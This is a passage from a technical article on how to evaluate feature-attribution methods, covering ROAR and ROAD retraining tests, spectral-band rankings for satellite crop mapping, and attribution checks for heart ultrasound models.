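| SmoothGrad-Squared | 11.09 | 8.34 | 12.40 |
| VarGrad | 10.41 | 15.69 | 9.23 |

The three simple methods (gradients, integrated gradients and guided backpropagation, a gradient variant that passes only positive signals back through the network) all did worse than a random ranking and worse than the edge filter, which doesn't use the network. Hooker and colleagues say this was true at every share removed, but in their figures guided backpropagation is slightly ahead of the random ranking at 10 per cent on all three datasets.

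The last two methods did far better. Both add random noise to the image 15 times and compute a gradient map each time. SmoothGrad-Squared averages the squares of the 15 maps, and VarGrad takes their variance. Plain SmoothGrad, which averages the maps without squaring, did very badly. On Birdsnap, removing the 90 per cent of pixels it ranked highest lowered accuracy only from 66.65 to 65.02 per cent.

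The sign of the scores probably explains part of this. The simple methods and plain SmoothGrad rank a strongly negative pixel below a pixel with a score of zero, so the strongly negative pixels are removed last, and the new network has to learn from them after 90 per cent removal. When Hooker and colleagues squared the simple methods' scores before ranking, all three became slightly better than random. Squaring alone does not explain the much larger gains of SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad, and Hooker and colleagues did not offer an explanation for them.

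### What a small drop in accuracy means

Hooker and colleagues give two possible reasons for a small drop in accuracy. The original network may not have used the removed pixels, in which case the ranking is poor, or it may have used them but the same information survives in other pixels. The second reason is plausible for photographs because neighbouring pixels are so similar.

"A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks", which introduced ROAR, suggests that redundancy should be recognisable from the shape of the accuracy curve, because accuracy should fall sharply once the last copy of the information is removed. This works only if the ranking puts all the copies fairly high. If it puts one copy first and another last, the curve stays flat almost to the end and looks the same as the curve of a poor ranking. The paper also warns that ROAR is unsuitable for models that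 use only one of several redundant inputs, unless the analyst recomputes the scores after each retraining.

To show why retraining is necessary, Hooker and colleagues built a dataset with 16 inputs, only 4 of which contained the signal. They ranked the other 12 as most important, which is the worst possible order. When they retrained the model, accuracy held steady until all 12 had been removed, but without retraining it fell quickly. They treat this drop as an error in the test that skips retraining.

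The frozen test correctly measured the predictive contribution of the 12 inputs without signal. All 16 inputs shared a noise term, and the least-squares model gave weight to those 12 because subtracting them cancels some of the noise in the other 4. Removing them therefore damages the fitted model. ROAR found no loss because a retrained model can cancel the noise using the 4 informative inputs alone.

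### When the blanks reveal the class

A retrained network can also do well because the blanked-out regions reveal the class. *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods* (Rong, Leemann and colleagues, 2022) illustrates this with a task of classifying images by whether an object is on the left or right. A good attribution map marks the object, so ROAR blanks out the left side in one class and the right side in the other. The retrained network can then be perfectly accurate just by checking which side is blank, so accuracy doesn't drop and the object appears not to matter.

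They describe the leak in terms of mutual information, which measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. Let $C$ be the class, $M$ the mask (the record of which pixels were removed) and $x'$ the altered image. Then

$$I(x';C) = I(x';C \mid M) + I(M;C) - I(M;C \mid x')$$

The left side is the information the altered image contains about the class, which limits how accurate a new network can be. The first term on the right is the information in the remaining pixels, the only part the test is meant to measure. The second is the information the mask contains about the class, and the third is what the mask would add to the altered image. If the blanks are easy to recognise, the altered image already shows the mask, so the third term is zero and does not offset the second.

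Rong and colleagues measured this leak on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. They trained a network on the masks alone, without pixel values. With masks from a smoothed version of integrated gradients, it reached almost 80 per cent accuracy, compared with 85 per cent for one trained on the full images. A second small network distinguished blanked pixels from original ones almost without error, so a retrained classifier could do the same.

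The leak may also have affected Hooker and colleagues' results. When they kept only the top 10 per cent of ImageNet pixels, accuracy was 63.60 per cent for the random ranking, 67.63 for gradients and 71.03 for guided backpropagation. Removing the top 90 per cent also left more information than removing pixels at random. An informative mask would help a new network in both tests, and so would the sign problem, because the two ends of the ranking contain the largest positive and the largest negative scores. The published accuracies can't show how much each contributed.

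Rong and colleagues' remedy is to make removed pixels hard to detect by filling each one with a weighted average of its eight neighbours plus a little noise. Direct neighbours have a weight of $\tfrac16$ each and diagonal neighbours $\tfrac1{12}$. They solve for all the missing values together when neighbouring pixels are also missing.

To test the remedy, they ranked eight attribution methods twice, once by removing the most important pixels first and once by removing the least important first. When they filled the removed pixels with a constant value and retrained the classifier, the rank correlation between the two rankings was −0.01, so a method's position in one was almost unrelated to its position in the other. With the new filling, the correlation rose to 0.61.

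The new filling also made retraining nearly unnecessary for ranking the methods. When the most important pixels were removed first, the rankings with and without retraining had a correlation of 0.84, up from 0.15 with constant blanks. ROAD ("remove and debias") therefore uses the new filling and leaves the network frozen. Evaluating one attribution method took 33 seconds with ROAD and about 65 minutes with ROAR. However, the improvement may not generalise. According to *On the Evaluation Consistency of Attribution-based Explanations* (2024), ROAD does no better than simple baselines on a more varied set of models and datasets.

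### Why smooth maps score well

Another objection is that ROAR scores may depend on how scattered the removed pixels are. Khakzar, Baselizadeh and colleagues (2019), in *Improving Feature Attribution through Input-specific Network Pruning*, used ROAR to compare two versions of their attribution method. The version with blurrier maps did better, although the other gave finer detail. They suggested that fine-grained maps leave parts of an object visible between the blanked pixels, while blurrier maps cover the whole object.

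Zhang, Li and colleagues directly tested this idea on CIFAR-10 in *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021). Their detailed maps did slightly worse than the smooth maps from two other methods, but the difference disappeared after they smoothed their own.

Song, Cha and Seo (2026), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, turned this observation into a general argument. Suppose an analyst blurs an attribution map without looking at the image, its label or the network. By the data processing inequality, blurring can discard information about the network but cannot add any. So if the blurred map gets a better ROAR score, the improvement can't be due to the map containing more information about the network.

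They prove with a two-pixel example that ROAR can give attribution maps a better score after the maps lose all information about the models. Each pixel is an independent coin flip, and the class equals the first pixel. The attribution maps rank the first pixel highest for half of the models and the second pixel highest for the other half. When ROAR removes the top-ranked pixel and retrains, accuracy is 50 per cent for the first half and 100 per cent for the second, an average of 75 per cent. If every map is then overwritten with the same scores, which rank the first pixel highest, average accuracy falls to 50 per cent. Under ROAR this counts as an improvement, even though the maps no longer depend on the models.

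This proves only that a less informative map can get a better score. Overwriting the maps so that the second pixel ranked first would have raised accuracy to 100 per cent and made the score worse. Experiments are needed to show whether smoothing usually helps with real images.

In one experiment without attribution, Song and colleagues removed either scattered random pixels or a single random rectangle of the same total area from the images in CUB-200, a set of bird photographs, then retrained the classifier. The table shows the accuracy in per cent.

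| Share removed | Random pixels | One random rectangle |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 75.56 | 65.86 |
| 30% | 72.69 | 43.84 |
| 50% | 70.99 | 28.15 |
| 70% | 67.72 | 17.05 |
| 90% | 61.95 | 5.33 |

Neither choice depends on the network, but at 50 per cent removal the rectangle lowers accuracy by 43 points more than the other. These networks started from weights trained on intact ImageNet photographs, whereas ROAR calls for random starting weights. The exact figures might differ under the original procedure, but a gap this wide is very unlikely to reverse.

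Song and colleagues then blurred real attribution maps and a few baseline maps on CIFAR-10, CUB-200 and SVHN, a set of house-number photographs. Blurring lowered the average retrained accuracy in 76 of 81 comparisons. The comparisons are not independent, because they share datasets and methods, and some of the differences were small. Blurring also lowered accuracy under ROAD in 78 of 81 comparisons, so hiding the blanks evidently does not remove the advantage of smooth maps.

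Even without added blurring, smoother maps tended to get better ROAR scores. Song and colleagues measured smoothness by total variation, the sum of the differences between neighbouring values in the mask. In a linear fit, this measure accounted for 82 to 95 per cent of the variation in accuracy among attribution methods, depending on the dataset and the share removed. The blurring experiment shows that smoothness itself affects the scores. The correlation alone would not show this, because better methods might happen to produce smoother maps.

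The bias makes the success of SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad harder to interpret. Hooker and colleagues noticed that both seemed to remove whole objects, while the other methods removed scattered pixels. Part of the fall to about 10 per cent accuracy on ImageNet may therefore come from removing connected areas. Comparison with a random ranking of single pixels can't measure how much. A better control would be to remove pixels according to another photograph's map, which is just as smooth but contains little information about the photograph being tested.

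Song and colleagues still accept ROAR and ROAD as tests, but advise against ranking attribution methods by these scores alone. They recommend also reporting the total variation of the maps and keeping in mind that the structure of the data affects the results, however good the model or the explanation is. Their experiments cover only images, and they expect the bias to take other forms in text or graphs.

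The rectangle result is valid if the question is necessity. A rectangle removes a patch of the bird together with the neighbouring pixels that could have replaced it, so a new network has less to learn from. But the large drop is not evidence that a map has found what the original network uses.

### Removing one channel from every image

Both problems disappear if the analyst removes the same whole channel, such as red, from every image. The mask is then identical for all classes, so it carries no information about the class. In Rong and colleagues' formula, $I(M;C)$ and $I(M;C \mid x')$ are both zero, so a new network's accuracy depends only on the information in the remaining channels. Smoothness can't favour one channel over another either, because each covers the whole image.

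However, the analyst must remove the same channel from every image. Suppose a network sorts tomatoes into ripe and unripe, and its most important channel is red for ripe ones and green for unripe ones. If the analyst removes the top-ranked channel from each photograph, the missing channel reveals the class. A new network could then be perfectly accurate even if the other channels contained only noise. Removing red from every photograph prevents this. The same problem arises with any input groups, including the shop's data feeds, if an analyst removes each case's highest-scoring group before retraining.

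Pixel-level ROAR tests whether an attribution method finds important pixels across a set of images, whereas channel-level retraining measures how necessary one named input group is. Channel-level retraining needs no attribution map, although an analyst can use one to choose which channels to test.

Redundancy is a problem for both versions, because a network trained without red may get much of the same information from green. In *Illusion of Explainability*, Tahiliani, Mathur and colleagues (2026) used whole-channel retraining on satellite bands to avoid the mask leak. Yet in their main run, a model trained on the five lowest-ranked bands was at least as accurate as one trained on the five highest-ranked.

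## Spectral bands in satellite crop mapping

A spectral band covers a whole image on every date, and people usually make decisions about it as a unit. A mapping company may want to know which bands its crop map needs, and the designers of a new satellite must choose which bands it will carry. Tahiliani and colleagues tested whether attribution scores can guide such choices by checking whether the scores look plausible to an expert, whether they predict how a trained network responds when bands are missing, and whether the highest-scoring bands are the best ones for training a new network.

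### Ten bands and two equally accurate networks

The PASTIS dataset contains images of 2,433 patches of French farmland from Sentinel-2, a European satellite mission. The U-TAE network assigns a crop to every pixel. Many crops look the same on any single date, so the network receives 38 to 61 images of each patch. Each image has ten bands: blue (B02), green (B03), red (B04), three red-edge bands (B05, B06 and B07), two near-infrared bands (B08 and B8A) and two short-wave infrared bands (B11 and B12). The red edge lies between red and infrared light, where the reflectance of healthy leaves rises steeply.

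The accuracy measure is mean intersection over union. For each crop, it divides the number of pixels correctly mapped as that crop by the number that are mapped as it, actually contain it, or both. It then averages the results over crops. A perfect map scores 1. The network scored 0.674 on all 18 crops in the data and 0.913 on the seven relatively easy crops that most of the experiments use.

Tahiliani and colleagues trained the seven-crop network twice with the same code, settings and random seed. Some operations on graphics processors give slightly different results each time, so training still produced two different networks. Run A scored 0.9131 and Run B scored 0.9137.

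Three methods then gave each band a score for each crop. Occlusion sets one band to zero on every date and records how far the probability of the correct crop falls. Because it uses only pixels where the crop actually grows, its score is closer to a measure of predictive contribution than of reliance. The sampled Shapley method starts from an input of zeros, adds the bands in 15 random orders and their reverses for each patch, and averages each band's effect. GradientSHAP, the slope-based method from the grocery example, here uses real pixel histories from the training data as references and sums absolute scores over the dates.

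### Plausible rankings that disagree crop by crop

These are the five highest bands for Run B, averaged over crops:

| Method | Highest-scoring bands, in order |
|---|---|
| GradientSHAP | B06, B04, B05, B11, B07 |
| Occlusion | B07, B11, B05, B08, B06 |
| Sampled Shapley | B07, B11, B08, B04, B05 |

Every band in the table is red, red-edge, near-infrared or short-wave infrared, all of which earlier research links to vegetation. *XAI-Guided Enhancement of Vegetation Indices for Crop Mapping* (2024) found the first red-edge and first short-wave infrared bands especially relevant for telling crops apart. *Opening the Black-Box* (2024), a review of explanation methods in remote sensing, describes a study in which red and near-infrared bands were essential for classifying land use.

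However, this check is very easy to pass. All of the ten bands except blue and green lie in those parts of the spectrum. Any list of five bands therefore includes at least three plausible ones, and a list drawn at random has a 22 per cent chance of containing only plausible bands.

For single crops, the methods agree much less. Tahiliani and colleagues compared the methods' band rankings using Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones. They did this for the raw bands and for a network trained on ten principal components, which are uncorrelated mixtures of the bands.

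| Pair of methods | Mean correlation, raw bands | Mean correlation, components | Crops with the same top band (raw) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GradientSHAP and occlusion | 0.16 | 0.61 | 1 of 7 |
| Shapley and occlusion | 0.78 | 0.79 | 4 of 7 |
| GradientSHAP and Shapley | 0.09 | 0.57 | 1 of 7 |

Averaging over crops hides these differences and can also hide real differences between crops. In *XAI-Guided Enhancement of Vegetation Indices for Crop Mapping*, soybean classification depended most on the first red-edge band, while rice classification also depended on the second short-wave infrared band.

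Shapley and occlusion may agree partly because they work similarly. Both replace bands with zeros and keep the sign of the change, while GradientSHAP does neither. Tahiliani and colleagues attribute most of the disagreement to correlation between bands, since GradientSHAP agrees much better with the other methods once the inputs are converted to uncorrelated components. That is reasonable evidence, but the comparison also uses a different trained network, and zeroing a component removes a mixture of bands, not just one. Correlation is probably a large part of the cause, though the experiment doesn't isolate its effect.

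### Masking bands in the frozen network

Tahiliani and colleagues tested the rankings on the frozen network using deletion and insertion curves. They used three removal baselines: zero, the band's mean over the dataset, and marginal values, which come from the same band in another patch chosen at random and so keep a realistic seasonal pattern. The table gives the areas under the curves for Run B. A good ranking has a small deletion area and a large insertion area.

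| Ranking | Zero: deletion | Zero: insertion | Mean: deletion | Mean: insertion | Marginal: deletion | Marginal: insertion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley | 0.074 | 0.641 | 0.225 | 0.472 | 0.250 | 0.386 |
| Occlusion | 0.079 | 0.556 | 0.226 | 0.458 | 0.242 | 0.411 |
| GradientSHAP | 0.260 | 0.176 | 0.299 | 0.330 | 0.286 | 0.324 |
| Random order | 0.245 | 0.246 | 0.343 | 0.352 | 0.324 | 0.326 |

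Shapley and occlusion beat the random order in every column, but their advantage depends heavily on the baseline. Shapley's lead over random in deletion falls from 0.171 with zeros to 0.118 with means and 0.074 with marginal values. Its lead in insertion falls more, from 0.395 to 0.120 and 0.060. The zero baseline favours both methods because their scores were computed with zeros. With marginal values, occlusion does slightly better than Shapley in Run B, though not in Run A.

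With zeros as the baseline, GradientSHAP does worse than a random order on both the deletion and insertion curves. With the other two baselines, it beats a random order on deletion but not on insertion. An auditor who ran only the zero-baseline test would reject GradientSHAP, while one who ran only the deletion test with the marginal baseline would accept it.

The results are good evidence that the Shapley and occlusion rankings reflect which bands matter to the frozen network. Starting with the lowest-ranked bands instead made the deletion area much larger and the insertion area much smaller. Run A's rankings passed the same tests. Its Shapley ranking had a marginal deletion area of 0.253 and a marginal insertion area of 0.397, compared with 0.326 and 0.327 for a random order.

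### Training new networks on the chosen bands

Tahiliani and colleagues next trained new networks on only the five highest or five lowest bands in a Shapley ranking. All the new networks trained for 50 epochs, compared with 91 for Runs A and B. Those given all ten bands scored 0.9106 on average.

| Ranking | Top five | Accuracy | Bottom five | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run A | B04, B07, B08, B11, B12 | 0.8893 | B02, B03, B05, B06, B8A | 0.9047 |
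| Run B | B04, B05, B07, B08, B11 | 0.9053 | B02, B03, B06, B8A, B12 | 0.8982 |
| Run A, by magnitude | B04, B06, B07, B11, B12 | 0.9014 | B02, B03, B05, B08, B8A | 0.8952 |

The figures for the first two rankings average five seeds, and those for the last average three.

In Run A, the bands ranked least important made a better training set than those ranked most important. An exact permutation test gave $p = 0.008$, the smallest value possible with five networks on each side, so every bottom-five network must have beaten every top-five network. Correcting for six comparisons raises the value to 0.048. The gap of about 0.015 is small compared with the loss of 0.107 from training on the green band alone, but its direction is the opposite of what the ranking implies.

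An arbitrary set of five bands scored 0.9021, close to the bottom five's score. To see how unusual Run A's top five was, Tahiliani and colleagues trained on twenty more random sets, all with the same seed. Run A's top five scored lowest of the 23 sets, at 0.8847, and the next lowest scored 0.8903. Most sets scored similarly. The standard deviation was 0.0058 across sets and 0.0040 across seeds for the same set. If these two sources of variation are independent, the real differences between sets have a standard deviation of about 0.004.

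Reusing the test patches to rank the bands could only have favoured the top bands, so it doesn't explain the result. Tahiliani and colleagues also varied which part of the dataset served as the test set. The bottom five bands did better in four of the five versions and tied in the other, so the direction is fairly consistent. The mean gap was 0.0088 ($p = 0.057$), which is weaker evidence than in the main comparison.

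The reversal did not appear with all 18 crops. The top five bands in that network's own ranking scored 0.005 above the bottom five and 0.006 above a random set, and neither difference was significant with three seeds. Using only five bands lowered the score by 0.026 to 0.032, whichever five were chosen, a larger drop than on the easier task. Training on the top one, two or three bands in Run A's ranking also gave about the same accuracy as training on the bottom one, two or three.

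### The band swap that reversed the result

Run B's ranking gave the opposite result, with the top five bands ahead of the bottom five on every seed ($p = 0.010$). Yet the two top fives differ by only one band, with the second short-wave infrared band (B12) in Run A's and the first red-edge band (B05) in Run B's. The bottom fives differ by the same two bands, with B05 in Run A's and B12 in Run B's.

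The table shows how swapping B05 and B12 between the two sets can reverse the result. Adding B05 instead of B12 to the four shared top bands raises accuracy from 0.8893 to 0.9053, a gain of 0.0160. Making the same change to the four shared bottom bands raises it from 0.8982 to 0.9047, a gain of 0.0065. Run A puts B05 in the bottom set and Run B puts it in the top set, so the gap between the sets shifts by the sum of the two gains, 0.0225. The top set therefore goes from 0.0154 below the bottom set in Run A to 0.0071 above it in Run B.

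The four bands that both runs rank in the top five have no clear advantage over the four that both rank in the bottom five. The top four average 0.897 over the two possible fifth bands, and the bottom four average 0.901.

B05 is only slightly more useful than B12 overall. Across the random sets, those with B05 scored just 0.003 higher on average than those without it, and B12 made a difference of less than 0.001. The much larger gain of 0.0160 therefore seems to depend on which other bands are in the set. No method that gives each band a single score can describe this dependence.

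### Rankings from equally accurate models

The Shapley rankings of the two runs had a correlation of 0.92, but using a cut-off to choose bands could still give different selections. Tahiliani and colleagues also trained two more networks with different seeds. Only B04, B07 and B08 ranked in the top five in all four networks.

Sampling error probably does not explain why B05 and B12 swapped places between the two runs. When Tahiliani and colleagues resampled the test patches, the 95 per cent interval for the difference between the two bands' scores excluded zero in both runs, but the difference had opposite signs. The two networks seem to have learned somewhat different ways to recognise the same crops.

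Researchers call the existence of many equally accurate but different models the Rashomon effect. Apicella, Isgrò and colleagues (2026) studied the sources of these differences in *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning*. They trained pools of 100 networks, varying only the starting weights, only the order of the training data, only the random switching-off of units during training, or all three. They then compared the highest-scoring features for pairs of networks that made the same prediction on the same input. Networks with similar accuracy could have different top features. On tabular data, varying the starting weights generally produced the least overlap in top features, while on images the sources of randomness differed less in their effect.

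Apicella and colleagues warn that different attributions are not conclusive evidence of different internal mechanisms, and the same caution applies to the crop networks. A direct check would be to mask B05 and B12 separately in each frozen network, using marginal values, and compare the losses. If Run A depends more on B12 and Run B more on B05, masking B12 should produce the larger loss in Run A and masking B05 the larger loss in Run B.

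Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, a preprint by independent researchers, argue that such instability is unavoidable when features are correlated. They want a ranking to be faithful to the model, stable under retraining, and complete, meaning that it orders every pair of features. Suppose two features are interchangeable, so training can produce a model that relies more on either one. A faithful ranking must change its order whenever retraining changes which feature the model relies on more, so it can't be stable. The only way to avoid this conflict is to rank the two features as tied, which makes the ranking incomplete.

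The proof is short and convincing for interchangeable features, but it doesn't directly cover B05 and B12, which measure different parts of the spectrum. Caraker and colleagues recommend averaging SHAP scores over at least 25 models and reporting ties. This suits someone choosing bands for a future network, because the average describes what training usually produces. It can mislead someone auditing the network already in use, which may depend on B12 even if most others don't.

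Other researchers report a range instead of an average. *Same Accuracy, Different Gene Panels* (2025) describes how Fisher and colleagues calculate upper and lower bounds on a variable's importance across all the models that perform well. If a band's lower bound is near zero, at least one good model can do without it, and if the lower bound is high, every good model relies on it. Two runs are too few to estimate this range, but they do show that the importance of B05 and B12 varies between runs.

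### Signed scores and magnitudes

The result also depends on how the analyst combines the scores for different crops. Suppose adding a band raises the probability of the correct crop by 0.10 for wheat and lowers it by 0.08 for corn. Its average signed score is 0.01, and its average magnitude is 0.09. A second band that raises both probabilities by 0.03 scores 0.03 on both measures. Averaging signed scores therefore ranks the second band higher, even though the first band's average magnitude is three times as large.

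Signed averages can show whether a band helps overall. To find out whether it influences the network, an auditor should use magnitudes, so that effects on different crops can't cancel. But if the auditor averages over patches before taking magnitudes, positive and negative effects within a crop may already have cancelled, and the audit can miss the band.

For Run A, switching from signed scores to magnitudes moved B06 into the top five and B08 out. B06 must have had a negative score for at least one crop, because otherwise its average would not have changed and it could not have overtaken B08. Models retrained on the new top five did 0.006 better than models retrained on the new bottom five, which again reverses the original result, although $p = 0.06$ with three seeds.

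Image resolution may contribute to this reversal. The blue, green, red and B08 bands have a resolution of 10 metres, finer than that of the other six. Tahiliani and colleagues say that every top and bottom five they compare contains two of these 10-metre bands. That is true of the signed rankings, but moving B08 to the bottom five leaves one in the top five and three in the bottom five. This comparison is therefore less controlled than the others, though resolution alone is unlikely to explain why the top five did better, since it had fewer 10-metre bands.

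In Run B, even the top band depends on how the scores are averaged. B07 ranks first by signed average, B08 by average magnitude or when all patches are pooled, and B04 when each crop's scores are first put on a common scale. Averaging magnitudes instead of signed scores moved B08 to first place in Run B but out of the top five in the other run.

The sign of a Shapley value has a different meaning when a model predicts a quantity. Engel, Byler and colleagues (2025), in *Mantis Shrimp*, trained networks to estimate a galaxy's redshift, the stretching of its light towards longer wavelengths, which increases with distance. They scored nine bands by replacing the galaxy's light in a band with background noise. Over much of the redshift range, optical bands had negative Shapley values and an infrared band had the highest positive value. A negative value means the band lowers the estimated redshift,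 which may well make the estimate more accurate. They therefore also report each band's share of the total absolute score.

### Counting how many independent bands there are

Tahiliani and colleagues suggest that many sets of bands perform alike because the bands carry overlapping information. They measure the overlap with the *participation ratio*, a soft count of the independent directions in which the data vary. If $\lambda_i$ are the eigenvalues of the bands' correlation matrix, which give the variance along each of those directions, the ratio is

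$$PR = \frac{\left(\sum_i \lambda_i\right)^2}{\sum_i \lambda_i^2}$$

If $n$ eigenvalues equal $c$ and the rest are zero, this gives $(nc)^2 / (nc^2) = n$. *Estimating Dimensionality of Neural Representations from Finite Samples* (2025) explains that lowering one of the $n$ eigenvalues, but not to zero, gives a value between $n - 1$ and $n$, because that direction then counts as less than one full dimension.

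There is no need to calculate the eigenvalues one by one. Their sum equals the sum of the matrix's diagonal, which is $k$ for $k$ bands because each band has a correlation of 1 with itself. The sum of their squares equals the sum of all the squared entries. With $r_{ij}$ for the correlation between bands $i$ and $j$,

$$PR = \frac{k^2}{k + \sum_{i \neq j} r_{ij}^2}$$

For two bands with correlation $\rho = 0.9$, the eigenvalues are $1 + \rho = 1.9$ and $1 - \rho = 0.1$, so

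$$PR = \frac{2^2}{1.9^2 + 0.1^2} = \frac{4}{3.62} \approx 1.10$$

The two bands vary almost like one, and adding more bands with the same correlation barely raises the measure. Mazzucato, Fontanini and La Camera (2015), in *Stimuli reduce the dimensionality of cortical activity*, applied the measure to recordings of neurons and showed that it cannot exceed $1/\rho^2$ when every pair has correlation $\rho$. For a correlation of 0.9, the limit is 1.23 for any number of bands.

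In cloud-free images, Run A's top five had a participation ratio of 2.39 and its bottom five 1.81. Across all 252 possible sets of five, the ratio ranged from 1.35 to 2.62, well below the maximum of 5. With clouds included, these ratios fell to between 1.08 and 1.45, because a cloud changes all the bands together.

Pairs of bands overlap less than a ratio of 2.39 may suggest. Solving the formula for the average squared correlation gives 0.27, which corresponds to a typical correlation of about 0.52. For the bottom five, it is about 0.66. Bands correlated at these levels are far from copies of each other, although several together can predict another much better than any one of them can.

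### Why redundancy does not settle the question

Two other results suggest that the bands carry overlapping information. Three principal components account for 98.4 per cent of the variance in all ten bands, and a simple classifier that uses the history of one pixel at a time stops improving after about four bands. A new network trained without some bands could therefore plausibly recover much of the missing information from the others.

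Tahiliani and colleagues also report that a network trained on all ten principal components scored 0.9144, about the same as one trained on the original bands. This result is weak evidence of whether the bands are redundant. Ten components contain the same information as the ten bands, so we would expect similar accuracy even if no two bands overlapped. Training on only the first three components would have been a more useful test.

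Redundancy also explains only why sets should perform alike, not why Run A's top five did significantly worse. Those bands overlap less than the bottom five and reconstruct more of the full spectrum's variance, 99 per cent against 93. They also performed better with the pixel classifier, ranking at the 92nd percentile of all 252 sets, while the bottom five ranked at the 19th. U-TAE can also use the shapes and surroundings of fields, so it may need different bands from a classifier that uses single pixels.

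None of the redundancy measures predicted accuracy across the 23 sets used to train U-TAE. Their rank correlations with accuracy were at most 0.30 in absolute value ($p \geq 0.16$). A modest link remains possible, because 23 sets is a small sample and random variation between seeds would weaken any real relationship. But an analyst can't use these measures to choose the best five bands.

One reason is that the participation ratio depends only on the variance in the bands, not on what the network has to predict. Suppose two normally distributed bands have a correlation of 0.9 and the same mean and variance, and the crop depends only on which band is brighter. The ratio is still 1.10, although both bands together identify the crop perfectly. With only one band, the best possible classifier is right about 57 per cent of the time. The difference between the bands accounts for 5 per cent of the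 variance but contains all the information about the crop.

### Choosing bands and explaining the trained network

These experiments give strong reason not to rely on a single attribution ranking when choosing five bands. The result changed with the training run and the averaging method, and the clear reversal disappeared with 18 crops. The experiments used only one type of network on French farmland, so rankings may be clearer for other sensors or crops.

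There is often no need to choose among spectral bands. In *Early Yield Prediction for Sugar Beet Fields using Satellite Data* (2026), networks trained on all the Sentinel-2 bands predicted yields better than those trained on hand-picked bands or standard vegetation indices. Using every band added almost no computation, because only the network's first layer changed. Choosing bands matters more to a satellite designer than to a company that already receives all of them.

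The retraining results do not show that Run A's scores misrepresent Run A. Its network may depend heavily on B12 even though a new network does better with B05, just as the rainfall forecaster for Bengaluru relied on past rainfall that a new model did not need. The masking tests are the relevant evidence for the trained network, and the Shapley and occlusion rankings passed them.

Those tests support the general order of the bands but don't show that the model ignores any low-scoring band. In Run A, even the five lowest-ranked bands had positive average Shapley values. To check for a missed group, an auditor would have to mask a low-ranked band, or several together, and look at the change for each crop and place. The area under a curve averaged over all crops and places is too coarse to reveal a missed group.

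### Bands that matter only in some places

A band can have a low average score because it matters in only a small part of the image. Suppose the near-infrared band changes the output by 0.40 in 5 per cent of an image, such as along the edges of fields, and has no effect elsewhere. Its average effect is 0.02, so it ranks below a band that changes the output by 0.03 everywhere, even though its effect along those edges is much larger.

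In *Spectral-Spatial Interpretation*, Ma, Yang and Townsend (2026) score each band separately in each cell of a grid. For each cell, they compute Shapley values for its bands by replacing them with a baseline while leaving the rest of the image unchanged. The scores in a cell add up to the change in the model's output from replacing the whole cell.

One test of whether location matters compared the full scores, which rate each band at each location, with a simplified version that multiplies one map of important places by one list of important bands. The simplified version assumes that the relative importance of the bands is the same everywhere. When mean values replaced the removed bands, the full scores had a smaller deletion area, which is better, on both datasets. On EuroSAT, a set of 13-band Sentinel-2 images of different land types, the area was 0.140 for the full scores and 0.168 for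 the simplified ones. On six-band images of burn scars, the areas were 0.155 and 0.166.

The advantage is modest compared with the uncertainty, which was about 0.02 for each EuroSAT figure and 0.01 for each burn-scar figure. With zeros as the baseline, the simplified scores did slightly better on burn scars, at 0.118 against 0.120. Local effects can disappear in an average as a matter of arithmetic, but it is less clear how often this changes the conclusion for real satellite images.

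Scoring one cell at a time can also miss a band. If neighbouring cells show the same crop, replacing near-infrared in one cell may change nothing, because the network can still use near-infrared from the surrounding cells as a copy. An auditor can guard against this by also masking the band over a whole field.

A band's importance can vary between cases, just as it can between places. In the galaxy study, the importance of the green optical band fell quickly at a redshift of about 0.4. Astronomers would expect this, because a sharp step in the spectra of many galaxies moves out of that band at about that redshift. An average over all galaxies would blur the change.

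Engel and colleagues also retrained their networks leaving out whole surveys. In the version that stacks all the images at the start, adding ultraviolet images to optical ones reduced the typical spread of the errors from 0.0351 to 0.0332. With infrared images already included, adding ultraviolet reduced it only from 0.0253 to 0.0244. Ultraviolet surveys detect mainly nearby galaxies, so the gain may be concentrated there, but the retraining results average over all distances. They also come from only one network per combination of surveys, and an earlier network about a hundred times smaller gained nothing from ultraviolet images when it already had the other two kinds.

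## Removing the heart chamber from an ultrasound model

Neighbouring cells can substitute for a masked patch of a satellite image. In a video, adjacent frames can also substitute for a masked region, because they show almost the same scene and a region removed from one frame is usually still visible in the next.

Han and Kim (2026) show how much this can matter in a study of two models that read ultrasound videos of the heart. Both models estimate the ejection fraction, the share of blood that the left ventricle, the heart's main pumping chamber, pushes out with each beat:

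$$EF = \frac{V_{\text{full}} - V_{\text{empty}}}{V_{\text{full}}}$$

A ventricle that holds 120 ml when full and 50 ml after contracting has an ejection fraction of 58 per cent. An expert calculates this by hand by outlining the ventricle in one frame where it is fullest and one where it is emptiest. In EchoNet-Dynamic, a public collection of 10,030 heart ultrasound videos, each video covers several beats but has outlines for only these two frames. *Left Ventricle Segmentation in Echocardiography with Transformer* gives the example of a three-second video, recorded at 50 frames a second, with outlines on frames 48 and 68.

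### Overlap with the expert's outline

Researchers often judge attribution maps for these models by comparing their overlap with the expert's outline to the overlap expected by chance. They usually set the chance level to the share of the picture that the outline covers. If the ventricle fills 10 per cent of the picture, they expect a map with no information to put 10 per cent of its total score inside the outline.

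That would be right if uninformative maps were spread evenly over the picture, but the layout of the scores in both of Han and Kim's models leaves patterns in a map even when it contains no information about the particular video. One model is a transformer, whose scores lie on a coarse grid of blocks, and the other is a convolutional network, whose scores lie on a shrunken version of the picture. Han and Kim therefore measure chance by putting random maps through the same scoring steps. If random maps put 14 per cent of their score inside the outline, a real map with 42 per cent is at 3 times measured chance, although the area ratio would give 4.2.

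The measured chance level differed by a third between adults and children. If chance were 9 per cent in one group and 12 per cent in the other, for example, the same raw overlap of 36 per cent would be 4 times chance in the first group and 3 times chance in the second.

Model A scored 3.55 times measured chance, and model B scored 4.20 times. The score only compares a map with a drawing, and neither the map nor the drawing shows what happens to the prediction when the ventricle changes. B's score is 18 per cent higher, so a reader would probably conclude that B depends on the ventricle slightly more than A does, but the scores don't establish this.

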